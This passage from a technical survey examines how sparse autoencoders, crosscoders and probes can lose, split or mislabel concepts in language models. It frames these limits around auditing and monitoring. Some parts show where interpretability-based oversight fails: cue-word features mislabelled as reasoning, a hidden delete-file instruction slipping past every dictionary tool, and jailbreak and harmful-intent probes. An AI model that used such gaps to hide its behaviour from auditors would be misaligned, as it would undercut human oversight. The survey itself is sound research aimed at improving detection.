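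On the artificial data, this method recovered the manifolds even from diluted dictionaries. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features they had already matched to colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, worked about as well as Ising couplings, so this small test does not show that the Ising model is necessary.

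They then ran the method without labels on a dictionary of 32,768 features and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Auditors want discoveries of this kind, but the steering experiments did not test whether the model uses this manifold.

The method is still unreliable because features that respond to more than one concept link unrelated groups. Dilution also produces both positive and negative couplings, so the groups are least distinct in the regime where trained SAEs were found.

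The fragments of a shattered concept may also look unrelated, even in a large sample, if the concept is rare. Suppose two features are each active at one position in 100. In a million positions, they would be active together about 100 times by chance, so finding no joint activations would clearly show that they exclude each other. If each is active at one position in 10,000, chance predicts only 0.01 joint activations, so finding none is almost no evidence that they do.

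The alternative is a dictionary that produces fewer fragments. Dalili and Mahdavi's design, SASA, uses small groups of directions that each switch on or off as a whole, and a further penalty removes directions that a group does not need. On an artificial circle, sphere and helix, five standard SAEs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of features, while SASA used one group. On GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, SASA reduced splitting and absorption, and matched or exceeded standard SAEs with about half the training data. The auditor can tell from a group which subspace the concept occupies, but still has to plot the activations within it to see whether they form a ring, a line or seven clusters.

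### Does good reconstruction preserve the concept?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many complaints about SAEs are really complaints about reading features one at a time, because a dictionary that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry somewhere. This is a fair defence when an auditor already suspects a concept. Although the concept of age is split across many features, an auditor worried about how a model treats age knows which ones to combine. They can collect prompts for different ages, add up those features' contributions and look at the resulting curve.

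The argument is weaker when nobody suspects the concept, because the auditor then depends on the grouping method, which has the problems described above. High average reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary has captured a rare concept. The main experiments used dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. A concept that is active at one position in 1,000, and accounts for 5 percent of the variance there, contributes only 0.005 percent of the total, so a dictionary could miss it completely and still exceed 85 percent.

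Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B leave out. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation and tried to predict this error from the activation with a single matrix. Depending on the dictionary, the matrix explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance. They could predict the size of the error more accurately, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance in most layers.

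A concept missing from the dictionary would leave an error of this predictable kind. If fur and snow have perpendicular directions and the dictionary has no snow feature, the error is the snow part of the activation, which a matrix can extract. The predictable part of the error also shrank as dictionaries grew. Much of it is therefore probably made up of concepts that the dictionary missed in practice but a larger one might find.

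The unpredictable part of the error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. A more powerful encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed this part. Adding it back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The researchers also trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.

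Some of the unpredictable part may come from concepts that dictionaries exclude by construction, but the dictionary's own mistakes can end up there too, because the reconstruction is a nonlinear function of the activation. Slicing a circle coarsely would leave this kind of error, since the error depends on where a point lies between two features. Finer slicing should reduce that error, but larger dictionaries did not reduce the unpredictable part. The experiments do not settle whether the unpredictable part comes from excluded concepts or ordinary error.

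Pairs of features seem to explain little of what a dictionary misses. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, predicted a dictionary's error on OpenLLaMA-3B from the strengths of its features and the products of those strengths. The prediction reduced the error by 23 percent, but sums of single features accounted for over 95 percent of that reduction.

### Onion codes

A clearer case of exclusion comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep everything they remember in a single activation. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. They tested three explanations of how the networks store the sequence. For each, they edited the activation to change the stored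 sequence and checked whether the network repeated the changed version.

| Numbers in the activation | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | Same directions, different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

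In the smallest networks, only the third explanation worked. These networks use one direction for each symbol, whatever its position, and encode the position in the vector's magnitude. Csordás and colleagues compare this to an onion, because the network has to remove the largest layer before it can read the next. Edits based on the third explanation also worked in large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so the evidence for onion codes in the smallest networks depends on the other two explanations having failed there.

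A toy version shows why a dictionary feature cannot express such a concept. Let symbol a have the direction (1, 0) and symbol b the direction (0, 1), and let the first symbol have size 1 and the second size 0.1. The four possible sequences are:

- a, a: (1.1, 0)
- a, b: (1, 0.1)
- b, a: (0.1, 1)
- b, b: (0, 1.1)

A feature for "a in second place" must score higher on (0.1, 1) than on (1, 0.1), so its second weight must be larger than its first. It must also score higher on (1.1, 0) than on (0, 1.1), which requires the first weight to be larger. No single standard feature can meet both requirements, so a larger dictionary or more data would not help. The middle concept on a ray is excluded as a single feature for the same reason.

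The strengths can still retain the information. A dictionary with one feature for a and one for b would represent the sequence a, b with strengths of 1 and 0.1. The auditor would probably misread this as a strong a and a weak b. A sparsity penalty could also remove the later symbols. With λ at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the best strength for a symbol of size s is s − 0.05, so a third symbol of size 0.01 would disappear from the output.

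Csordás and colleagues trained probes, not dictionaries, on these networks. For networks with a hidden state of 64 numbers, a linear probe and a small neural network both failed to recover the sequence, while a probe designed for the onion code recovered it almost perfectly. An ordinary probe would therefore miss the code too, even when trained on the correct labels.

It is unknown whether large language models store anything this way. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and their larger networks used separate subspaces. They suspect that onion codes could still appear in language models, which have to fit very many concepts into comparatively small activations.

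## Studies of trained models: concepts spread over positions and layers

The recurrent networks with onion codes have to store all their memory in one activation. A transformer can instead keep information at the position where it first appeared and retrieve it later through attention. A standard SAE takes its input from one position at one layer, so it misses any concept that exists only in the combination of several activations.

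An SAE can still find a concept that depends on distant evidence if attention has already brought that evidence to one position. In the earlier example of "Lovely weather" in a letter about a flood, the SAE could learn a feature for the sarcasm once information about the flood has reached the word "lovely".

### Features that peak in the wrong place

When a network gathers evidence from other positions, the position where a feature is active may not show what the feature represents. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained a Matryoshka SAE on each layer of CLIP's image model. One feature, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. Spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the image caused the activation.

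They found the causes by computing the feature's effective receptive field, the set of patches that drive its activation. The method starts from the feature's activation at one patch and works backwards through the SAE and the network, dividing the activation among the patches of the original image. An auditor who looked only at the most active patch would probably misread the feature, labeling it "floor" or dismissing it as noise, even though the dictionary contains the concept.

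To check the method, Han and colleagues ran an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Across the layers, it returned faster when they ranked patches by their effect on the feature than when they ranked them by the feature's activation. Ranking by effect helped a little even for features that peak in the right place.

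The test supports the choice of patches, but a score for each patch doesn't show how the patches combine. Han and colleagues report that the "despair" feature needs both pills and a face, but both would also score highly if either one were enough to activate it. Inserting the pills alone and then the face alone would test whether both are needed.

They also reviewed the first 100 features at each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match their receptive field. Such non-local features were rare before layer 9, where all of them were active only at the summary token. They were most common at layer 22, at about 14 percent, and included abstract concepts such as "three" and "knight in armour".

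The 14 percent figure is rough. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8 to 22 percent, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling was subjective. The first features in a Matryoshka SAE also normally belong to its smallest nested dictionary, which tends to hold the most general concepts, so the share may differ among later features.

### A loss that ignores the order of tokens

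In text, some information changes with every word and some, such as the topic or the speaker, lasts for many sentences. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that standard SAEs are badly suited to the lasting kind. An SAE's training loss has one term per token, and no term involves two tokens. Shuffling the stored activations before training would therefore leave the best dictionary unchanged. In statistical terms, the loss corresponds to a prior in which the codes z₁ to z_T of a text's tokens are independent:

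P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

Real activations are far from independent. In the language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80 percent of the variance of the next one, while 500 random vectors in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22 percent. Activations also varied along more dimensions later in a text, but a TopK dictionary allows the same number of active features at every token.

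The prior allows concepts that last across many tokens. If 50 consecutive activations all contain a direction for "recipe", one feature can be active on all 50. But the loss does not reward a feature for staying active, so the dictionary may split the concept among different features at different tokens.

Lubana and colleagues split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into two parts of equal energy, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in the codes from several tools, on a scale where 1 means the patterns are the same.

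| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The paper's own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict as much of each activation as it can, then encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparse code. It reconstructs activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE.

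The predictable code's high score on the slow part is partly built in, because the code is a weighted average of earlier tokens and averages change slowly. A test on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, has a similar weakness. Replacing "old" with "sailors" removes the ambiguity, but it hardly changed the similarities between the predictable codes for the subject, verb and object. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the code reflects the correct grammar, but a code that depended little on the current word would be just as stable.

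Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the model had to learn a new structure from its input. The researchers placed words such as "apple" and "car" on a small graph and gave the model a list of the words visited in a 500-step random walk. The model's predictions began to follow the graph's connections. The predictable code reproduced the graph's layout, while the standard SAEs recovered it only partially. When the researchers replaced the last word's code with another word's, the model's predictions changed to match the graph for 4 of 9 words. The same edit did not work with any other code.

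The predictable code can show where one event in a story ends and the next begins, or which speaker is talking. Its drawback for an auditor is that it is not sparse, so it does not produce a short list of features to label.

### Rewarding features that stay on

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sparse code but changes the loss. The T-SAE sets aside a fifth of its features for information that persists across tokens. An extra loss term encourages these features' code for each token to be closer to their code for the previous token than to codes from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, features that never changed would score perfectly.

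On Gemma-2-2B, the T-SAE explained 75 percent of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE. Bhalla and colleagues also measured how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother features. The T-SAE's features for lasting information scored 0.10, against 0.15 for the corresponding group in the Matryoshka SAE. Its remaining features were less smooth than the Matryoshka's (0.15 against 0.12), and the overall scores were almost equal (0.13 against 0.14). The new loss therefore seems mainly to have sorted lasting and momentary information into separate groups. This still helps an auditor, who can read the features for lasting information first.

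The choice of tokens to compare affects what the T-SAE finds. On the small model Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour made probes 11 percentage points better at identifying which exam question a token came from, but 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech.

Bhalla and colleagues applied their method to a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Some features that were more active on rejected answers had expected labels, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others, such as "quotes and speech", seemed unrelated to the choices until the researchers read the texts and found that annotators had often preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one. A model trained on these choices might therefore learn to be brief and unhelpful. The Matryoshka SAE's top features included "specific bicycle components",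 which did not help reveal this pattern.

The T-SAE's encoder still reads one position at a time. It can favour a lasting concept that the network encodes in each activation, but it cannot find one that exists only across several activations.

### Reasoning traces and the word "wait"

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, and a step such as abandoning a failed plan can extend over many tokens. Researchers have reported SAE features for reasoning, which they usually identify by selecting features that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or only to its typical vocabulary.

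One study took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from non-reasoning text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Researchers then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary web text. This raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that might activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning text that might not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

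This is a demanding test, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few failures for each feature. Running it on features whose meaning nobody disputes would show how many of them pass. Still, the word-insertion results alone show that many features labelled "reasoning" may be features for words like "wait". This mislabelling could falsely reassure an auditor who uses such a feature to monitor reasoning.

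Ma and colleagues also show how sparsity could cause the problem. Suppose an activation contains a cue word at strength 1 and a reasoning component of the same total length, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions at strength 0.1 each. With λ at 0.1, the sparsity penalty lowers every strength by 0.05, so the cue keeps 95 percent of its strength and the reasoning component keeps half. If the component is spread over 400 directions, each has a strength of 0.05 and the penalty reduces them all to zero, while the cue still keeps 95 percent.

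In this calculation, the dictionary loses the reasoning even though its directions are perfect. But Ma and colleagues tested only single features, and they note that information about reasoning could be spread over many.

### Averaging over longer passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, changed the dictionary's input by averaging activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. This favours weak but lasting signals. For example, a cue with strength 1 on 2 of 100 tokens averages 0.02, while a signal with strength 0.1 on all 100 tokens averages 0.1, five times as much.

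The researchers trained several dictionaries on Qwen3.5-9B and looked in each for a feature that detects backtracking. A feature that only detects the word "wait" would miss the backtracking in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and wrongly flag "Please wait by the entrance". When the researchers removed the usual cue words from reasoning passages, the best feature from the averaged dictionary still detected 66 percent of the cases. The best features from a BatchTopK SAE and a T-SAE each detected less than 5 percent, so rewarding smoothness, as the T-SAE does, was not enough here. On the original passages, with cue words intact, the T-SAE had the highest detection rate across the types of reasoning tested.

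The model's activations therefore contained information about backtracking that the token-level dictionaries did not isolate in one feature. Wang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the backtracking feature, so an auditor who was not looking for backtracking could still overlook it among 65,536 others. The averaged dictionary should be easier to browse, though. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 percent represented a meaningful concept rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2 percent for BatchTopK.

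A second version encodes one passage and is trained to predict the average activation of its neighbour, which encourages features for what the two passages share. This version ranked the correct passage in its top five results 77.0 percent of the time when the task was to find another passage from the same document that shared few words with the first, compared with 64.1 percent for the T-SAE.

Averaging has its own drawbacks. A concept that is active on one token of 512 contributes only 0.2 percent of its strength to the average, so a hidden trigger word would probably disappear. Averaging also discards the order of the activations, so the order of events survives only if the activations themselves encode it. The version that predicts a neighbouring passage gains even less from representing something that occurs only once.

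Other tools use the natural units of chatbot text. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average over one turn of a conversation. A token-level SAE with 100 active features per token produces a million feature activations for a 10,000-token transcript, while this method produces a fixed number per turn. A language model judged the resulting descriptions of a turn to be more complete than those from token-level features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes one reasoning step at a time and gives its decoder the earlier steps, so the code only has to represent what the new step adds.

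### Crosscoders

Concepts can also be spread over layers. Suppose two neighbouring layers each add half of a concept's vector. A dictionary trained on what just one of these layers adds receives only half the concept. A dictionary trained on the full activation after both layers receives all of it, because each layer adds to the activation it gets. So concepts spread over layers are less of a problem for standard dictionaries than concepts spread over positions, if the auditor searches a late enough layer.

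Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that reads several layers at once. A crosscoder computes one code from the activations a₁ to a_L at the same position:

f = ReLU(W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W_L a_L + b)

It then reconstructs each layer from f, using a different set of directions for each layer. If a feature needs a total score above 0.5 and two layers contribute 0.4 each, neither layer would activate it alone. Together they contribute 0.8, which activates the feature with a strength of 0.3, the amount above the threshold.

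In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss because it didn't duplicate concepts at every layer. But it took about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs. Most of its features peaked at one layer, and many faded gradually over the layers before and after it.

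A feature's direction often changed considerably from layer to layer, even while the feature stayed strong. An auditor who matched features from separate dictionaries by direction could mistake one concept for several. The crosscoder links these features because they are active on the same inputs.

When a concept appears gradually over several layers, those layers may have built it together, or, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, one layer may have produced it and later layers amplified it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also distinguishes persistence from joint formation, and reports no published limit on how many concepts a network could spread across its layers.

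### How many layers a crosscoder feature uses

A feature with directions at many layers may not depend on all of them. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. They set one layer's activation to zero at a time and measured how much each feature changed. For each feature, they divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest. The result is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them.

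The same calculation on the sizes of the features' directions gave an average above 7, but the average for actual dependence was about 2. A feature can score about 2 without using exactly two layers. If removing one layer changes a feature by 80 percent and removing any of the others changes it by 10 percent, the score is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

Demou and colleagues consider this a failure of standard crosscoders and propose two changes. The first makes the weights for different layers share a common structure. The second hides random layers during training, so that features cannot rely on just one layer. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, for using single features to identify labels such as a text's topic or language.

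| Model | Separate SAEs | Crosscoder | Shared structure | Shared structure and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did much worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, so reading more layers doesn't by itself produce better features. Sharing the structure improved F1 the most, but on Pythia-410M it left the dependence score at about 2. That score doubled only when layers were also hidden, which lowered F1 on all four models. The improvement in F1 therefore doesn't seem to come from features that use more layers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

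A low dependence score may not be a failure, because if a concept persists unchanged through eight layers, reading one of them is enough. A high score is ambiguous. When any one of eight layers is missing, a feature that adds up eight equal copies of the same information loses an eighth of its strength, while a feature that needs all eight layers switches off completely. Both score 8, so the measure cannot distinguish persistence from joint formation. Hiding layers during training also favors features that can do without any one layer.

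### Concepts spread over attention heads

An attention layer may divide one step of its computation among several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones, called Lorsa heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each Lorsa head is meant to capture one interaction between a feature at one position and a feature at another.

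Lorsa recovered cleaner versions of some known behaviours, such as the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. In an automated test, its heads were about as interpretable as SAE features. Lorsa's output is closer to a relation than anything a standard dictionary produces, because it includes where the information came from and where it went. The work is at an early stage. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Progress on Attention* that they made attention superposition a priority partly because of a toy model, and they present their results as preliminary.

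### What the extended tools leave out

A crosscoder reads many layers at only one position, and an averaged dictionary reads many positions at only one layer. Both compute each feature's score as a weighted sum. A single crosscoder feature therefore cannot represent "layer 5 and layer 20 carry matching tags", because of the proof that a linear score cannot express "same". Reading every pair of activations separately is impractical, since a text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 30 layers has 30,000 activations and about 450 million pairs.

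Attention selects a few relevant positions, which makes the search manageable, and both Lorsa and Temporal Feature Analysis use it. But Lorsa describes only one layer's transfers at a time, so an auditor has to piece together a longer process from many heads.

The hardest case may be information that a model stores once and rarely uses. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to delete a certain file if its name comes up, and the name appears 20,000 tokens later. The model could leave the instruction at its original position until attention retrieves it. A standard SAE could show one feature for the instruction and another for the deletion, but no feature for the link between them. A T-SAE favors concepts that persist across tokens, and the instruction is absent from the activations in between. Averaging activations would dilute it, and a crosscoder would process the two positions separately.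 Lorsa could in principle show the transfer, but only if the auditor ran it on a text that contains the file's name.

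## Dictionaries and probes compared on the same labelled tasks

Researchers can use labelled data to measure directly what a dictionary loses. They train one classifier on a model's raw activations and another on the dictionary's feature strengths for the same texts, then compare how well the two predict the labels of new texts. If the classifier trained on activations does well and the other does poorly, the dictionary has lost the concept or scattered it across features.

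### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on dictionary features with classifiers trained on raw activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded activations at the last token of each text, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and used existing JumpReLU dictionaries with 16,000 to a million features. Each dictionary probe was a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. For the raw activations, they tried five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and small neural networks.

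They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, because a researcher does not know in advance which method will work best. They then checked whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved the result.

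With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having dictionary probes available slightly lowered the average AUC. The team had expected dictionaries to help more under difficult conditions, so they tested four:

- *Scarce data:* between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Imbalance:* between 5 and 95 percent of the examples are "yes".
- *Label noise:* up to half of the training labels are wrong.
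- *Shifted data:* the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

Dictionary probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled. On the eight tasks with shifted data, they often did worse than logistic regression. TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B also failed to beat the baselines in a repeat of the core tests.

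One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase. An auditor would have labelled the feature "living rooms", although it covered little more than the English words.

Some automatic labels were also misleading. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". On almost all tasks, AUC kept rising as the probe used more features. Fragmentation would produce this pattern, but extra features can also help by supplying clues that merely correlate with the task label.

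An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes when it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which dictionary probes outperformed probes on raw activations rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when they also let the raw-activation probes draw on the whole text by learning which tokens to focus on.

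### Lost information and harder reading

Peng and colleagues attribute these results to a reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. This loss alone does not imply that a linear probe will do worse on the features, because the nonlinear encoder can make a concept easier for the probe to detect while losing other information.

If mild, moderate and severe cases lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 on one ray, no linear probe on the activation can isolate the moderate case. If one dictionary feature turns on at distance 1.5 and another at 2.5, their strengths for the three cases are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting four times the second strength from the first gives 0, 0.5 and −0.5, so a linear probe on the features can isolate the moderate case.

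Few of the 113 tasks seem to work this way. Logistic regression was the best method on the raw activations more often than any alternative, including neural networks and decision trees. The comparison therefore mainly covers concepts that linear probes detect well, and is only weak evidence about relations or onion codes.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to measuring the lost information itself. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The shifted test set drew requests from different sources and used jailbreaks that were absent from training.

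A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single dictionary features did clearly worse. About 20 features together fit the training data but transferred less well to the shifted set. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the reconstructions. Their AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of probes on the raw activations for familiar requests, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set, or 0.039 lower with the dictionary trained further on chat data. A reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features, so any linear probe on it is also a linear probe on all the features. An ideal probe with access to every feature would therefore lose at most this much AUC. The dictionary kept most of the information about harmful intent, but no single feature captured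 it well.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may have learned the concept badly, or that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts into a useful direction. The result doesn't show which explanation is right. This result and similar ones from other groups led the team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

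### Better dictionaries and harder tests for probes

Newer SAE designs have not clearly closed the gap between SAEs and probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same gap on artificial data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a dictionary method that narrowly beats raw activations. It solves for a sparse code separately for each input, instead of using an encoder to compute the code in one step, and it alternates this with improving the dictionary. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of probes on eight text datasets.

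| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE features | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Features from the slower method | 92.38 | 95.79 |

A lead of 0.17 percentage points would hardly matter to an auditor, but it shows that sparse codes can perform at least as well as raw activations.

The same work shows a weakness of linear probes. In one artificial test, the training data paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. A probe for concept 1 could therefore rely partly on concept 2. When the test data paired concepts 1 and 3, the slower dictionary method scored 0.92 and the linear probe scored 0.83. The dictionary method stayed ahead for up to about 500 concepts. With thousands, it could no longer learn a good dictionary and fell behind the probe.

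### The case for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that dictionaries are most useful when the researcher cannot name the concept in advance. In the 113 tasks, by contrast, the researcher names a concept and the tool has to detect it. Steering also starts from a chosen concept, and simple prompting beats dictionary features at making a model mention it.

A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher does not suspect that it is relevant, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who asks what makes people click on headlines may know what surprise is without suspecting that it is the answer. In a study that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers trained a dictionary on headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than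 topic models or prompting a language model directly. In another study, a model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. Further interventions confirmed this.

Discovery can also work with unreliable features, because a researcher can check whether their suggestions are wrong. Once a feature has suggested "surprise", the researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the link to clicks without using the feature again.

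This check catches false discoveries but not omissions. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious has no suggestion to test and must rely on the dictionary not to have missed anything. The negative results on known concepts are therefore relevant to unknown ones. For example, an auditor who had never considered harmful intent would have had to notice it in the feature list, where no single feature captured it as well as the probe did.

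The headline study also started with a known outcome, clicks, which narrowed thousands of features down to a few. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can do the same, but one without a suspicion has to browse the whole list.

Probes can sometimes reveal unexpected patterns in a dataset too. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, and one of the best dictionary features for the task was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team could have found this without a dictionary, because an ordinary probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. But Smith and colleagues, who used dictionary features to discover that only their harmless requests contained questions, doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes unless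 they had also read through the data.

A dictionary's main advantage over a probe is in finding the first example of a problem, since an auditor who has even a few examples can train a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with balanced data. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model, so the results may not carry over to complex misbehaviour.

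### What it means to find a concept

Whether a dictionary has "found" a concept depends on the standard. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples C. They compare it with θ, the set of inputs on which every feature in a chosen group is active, and distinguish three standards:

- The group *detects* C if θ includes all of C, apart from a part with probability zero.
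- It *separates* C if θ also excludes everything else in the data.
- It *approximates* C to within ε if θ and C differ only on a region of probability ε or less, counting possible activations that are absent from the data.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts contain a threat. A feature that is active on all 50 and on 150 other texts detects threats but does not separate them, and its F1 score is 0.4. If a second feature is active on all 50 threats but on only 10 of those 150 others, flagging only the texts where both features are active gives an F1 score of 0.91. A perfect score on these texts would still not rule out errors on kinds of text missing from the collection. Approximation requires ruling out those errors too.

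A feature that is active on every input detects every concept, so detection alone means little. An auditor browsing a feature list can easily notice a concept only if a single feature nearly separates inputs that contain the concept from those that don't, and that feature has a suitable label.

A group of features can separate more concepts than a single feature can. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU features can separate a concept if and only if no other data point lies within, or arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples. In the example with three degrees of severity, one feature could be active above distance 1.5 and another below 2.5, so both would be active only for the moderate case. No group could separate "mild or severe", because the moderate case lies between the two.

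The theorem shows that suitable features can exist, but training may not find them. In 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for features representing the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5 percent of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it represented something like "b near the start". A rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so an auditor relying on the held-out score could easily accept a wrong label. The mismatch may come from the model as well as the dictionary, since the model need not group words as people do.

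Combining features sometimes revealed a concept that neither feature showed alone. For example, one feature was active on forms of "add" and another on verbs about sorting, and both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete". But a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and some pairs that were often active together had no apparent meaning.

In another experiment, the team left all photographs of tench out of a dictionary's training data. Combinations of its features could still partly detect the fish. This is encouraging for finding unknown concepts, but the researchers chose which features to combine using labelled photographs, which an auditor who had never thought of tench would not have.

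Peng and colleagues cite the discovery of features for surprise, rabbits and the final digits of sums. These concepts are all easy to name, and their features were active in the cases being studied. Most of the unknown concepts that dictionaries can find are probably of this kind. Rare concepts often get no feature, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. When a concept is spread over many features, an auditor needs a reason to combine them.

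### What a probe can establish

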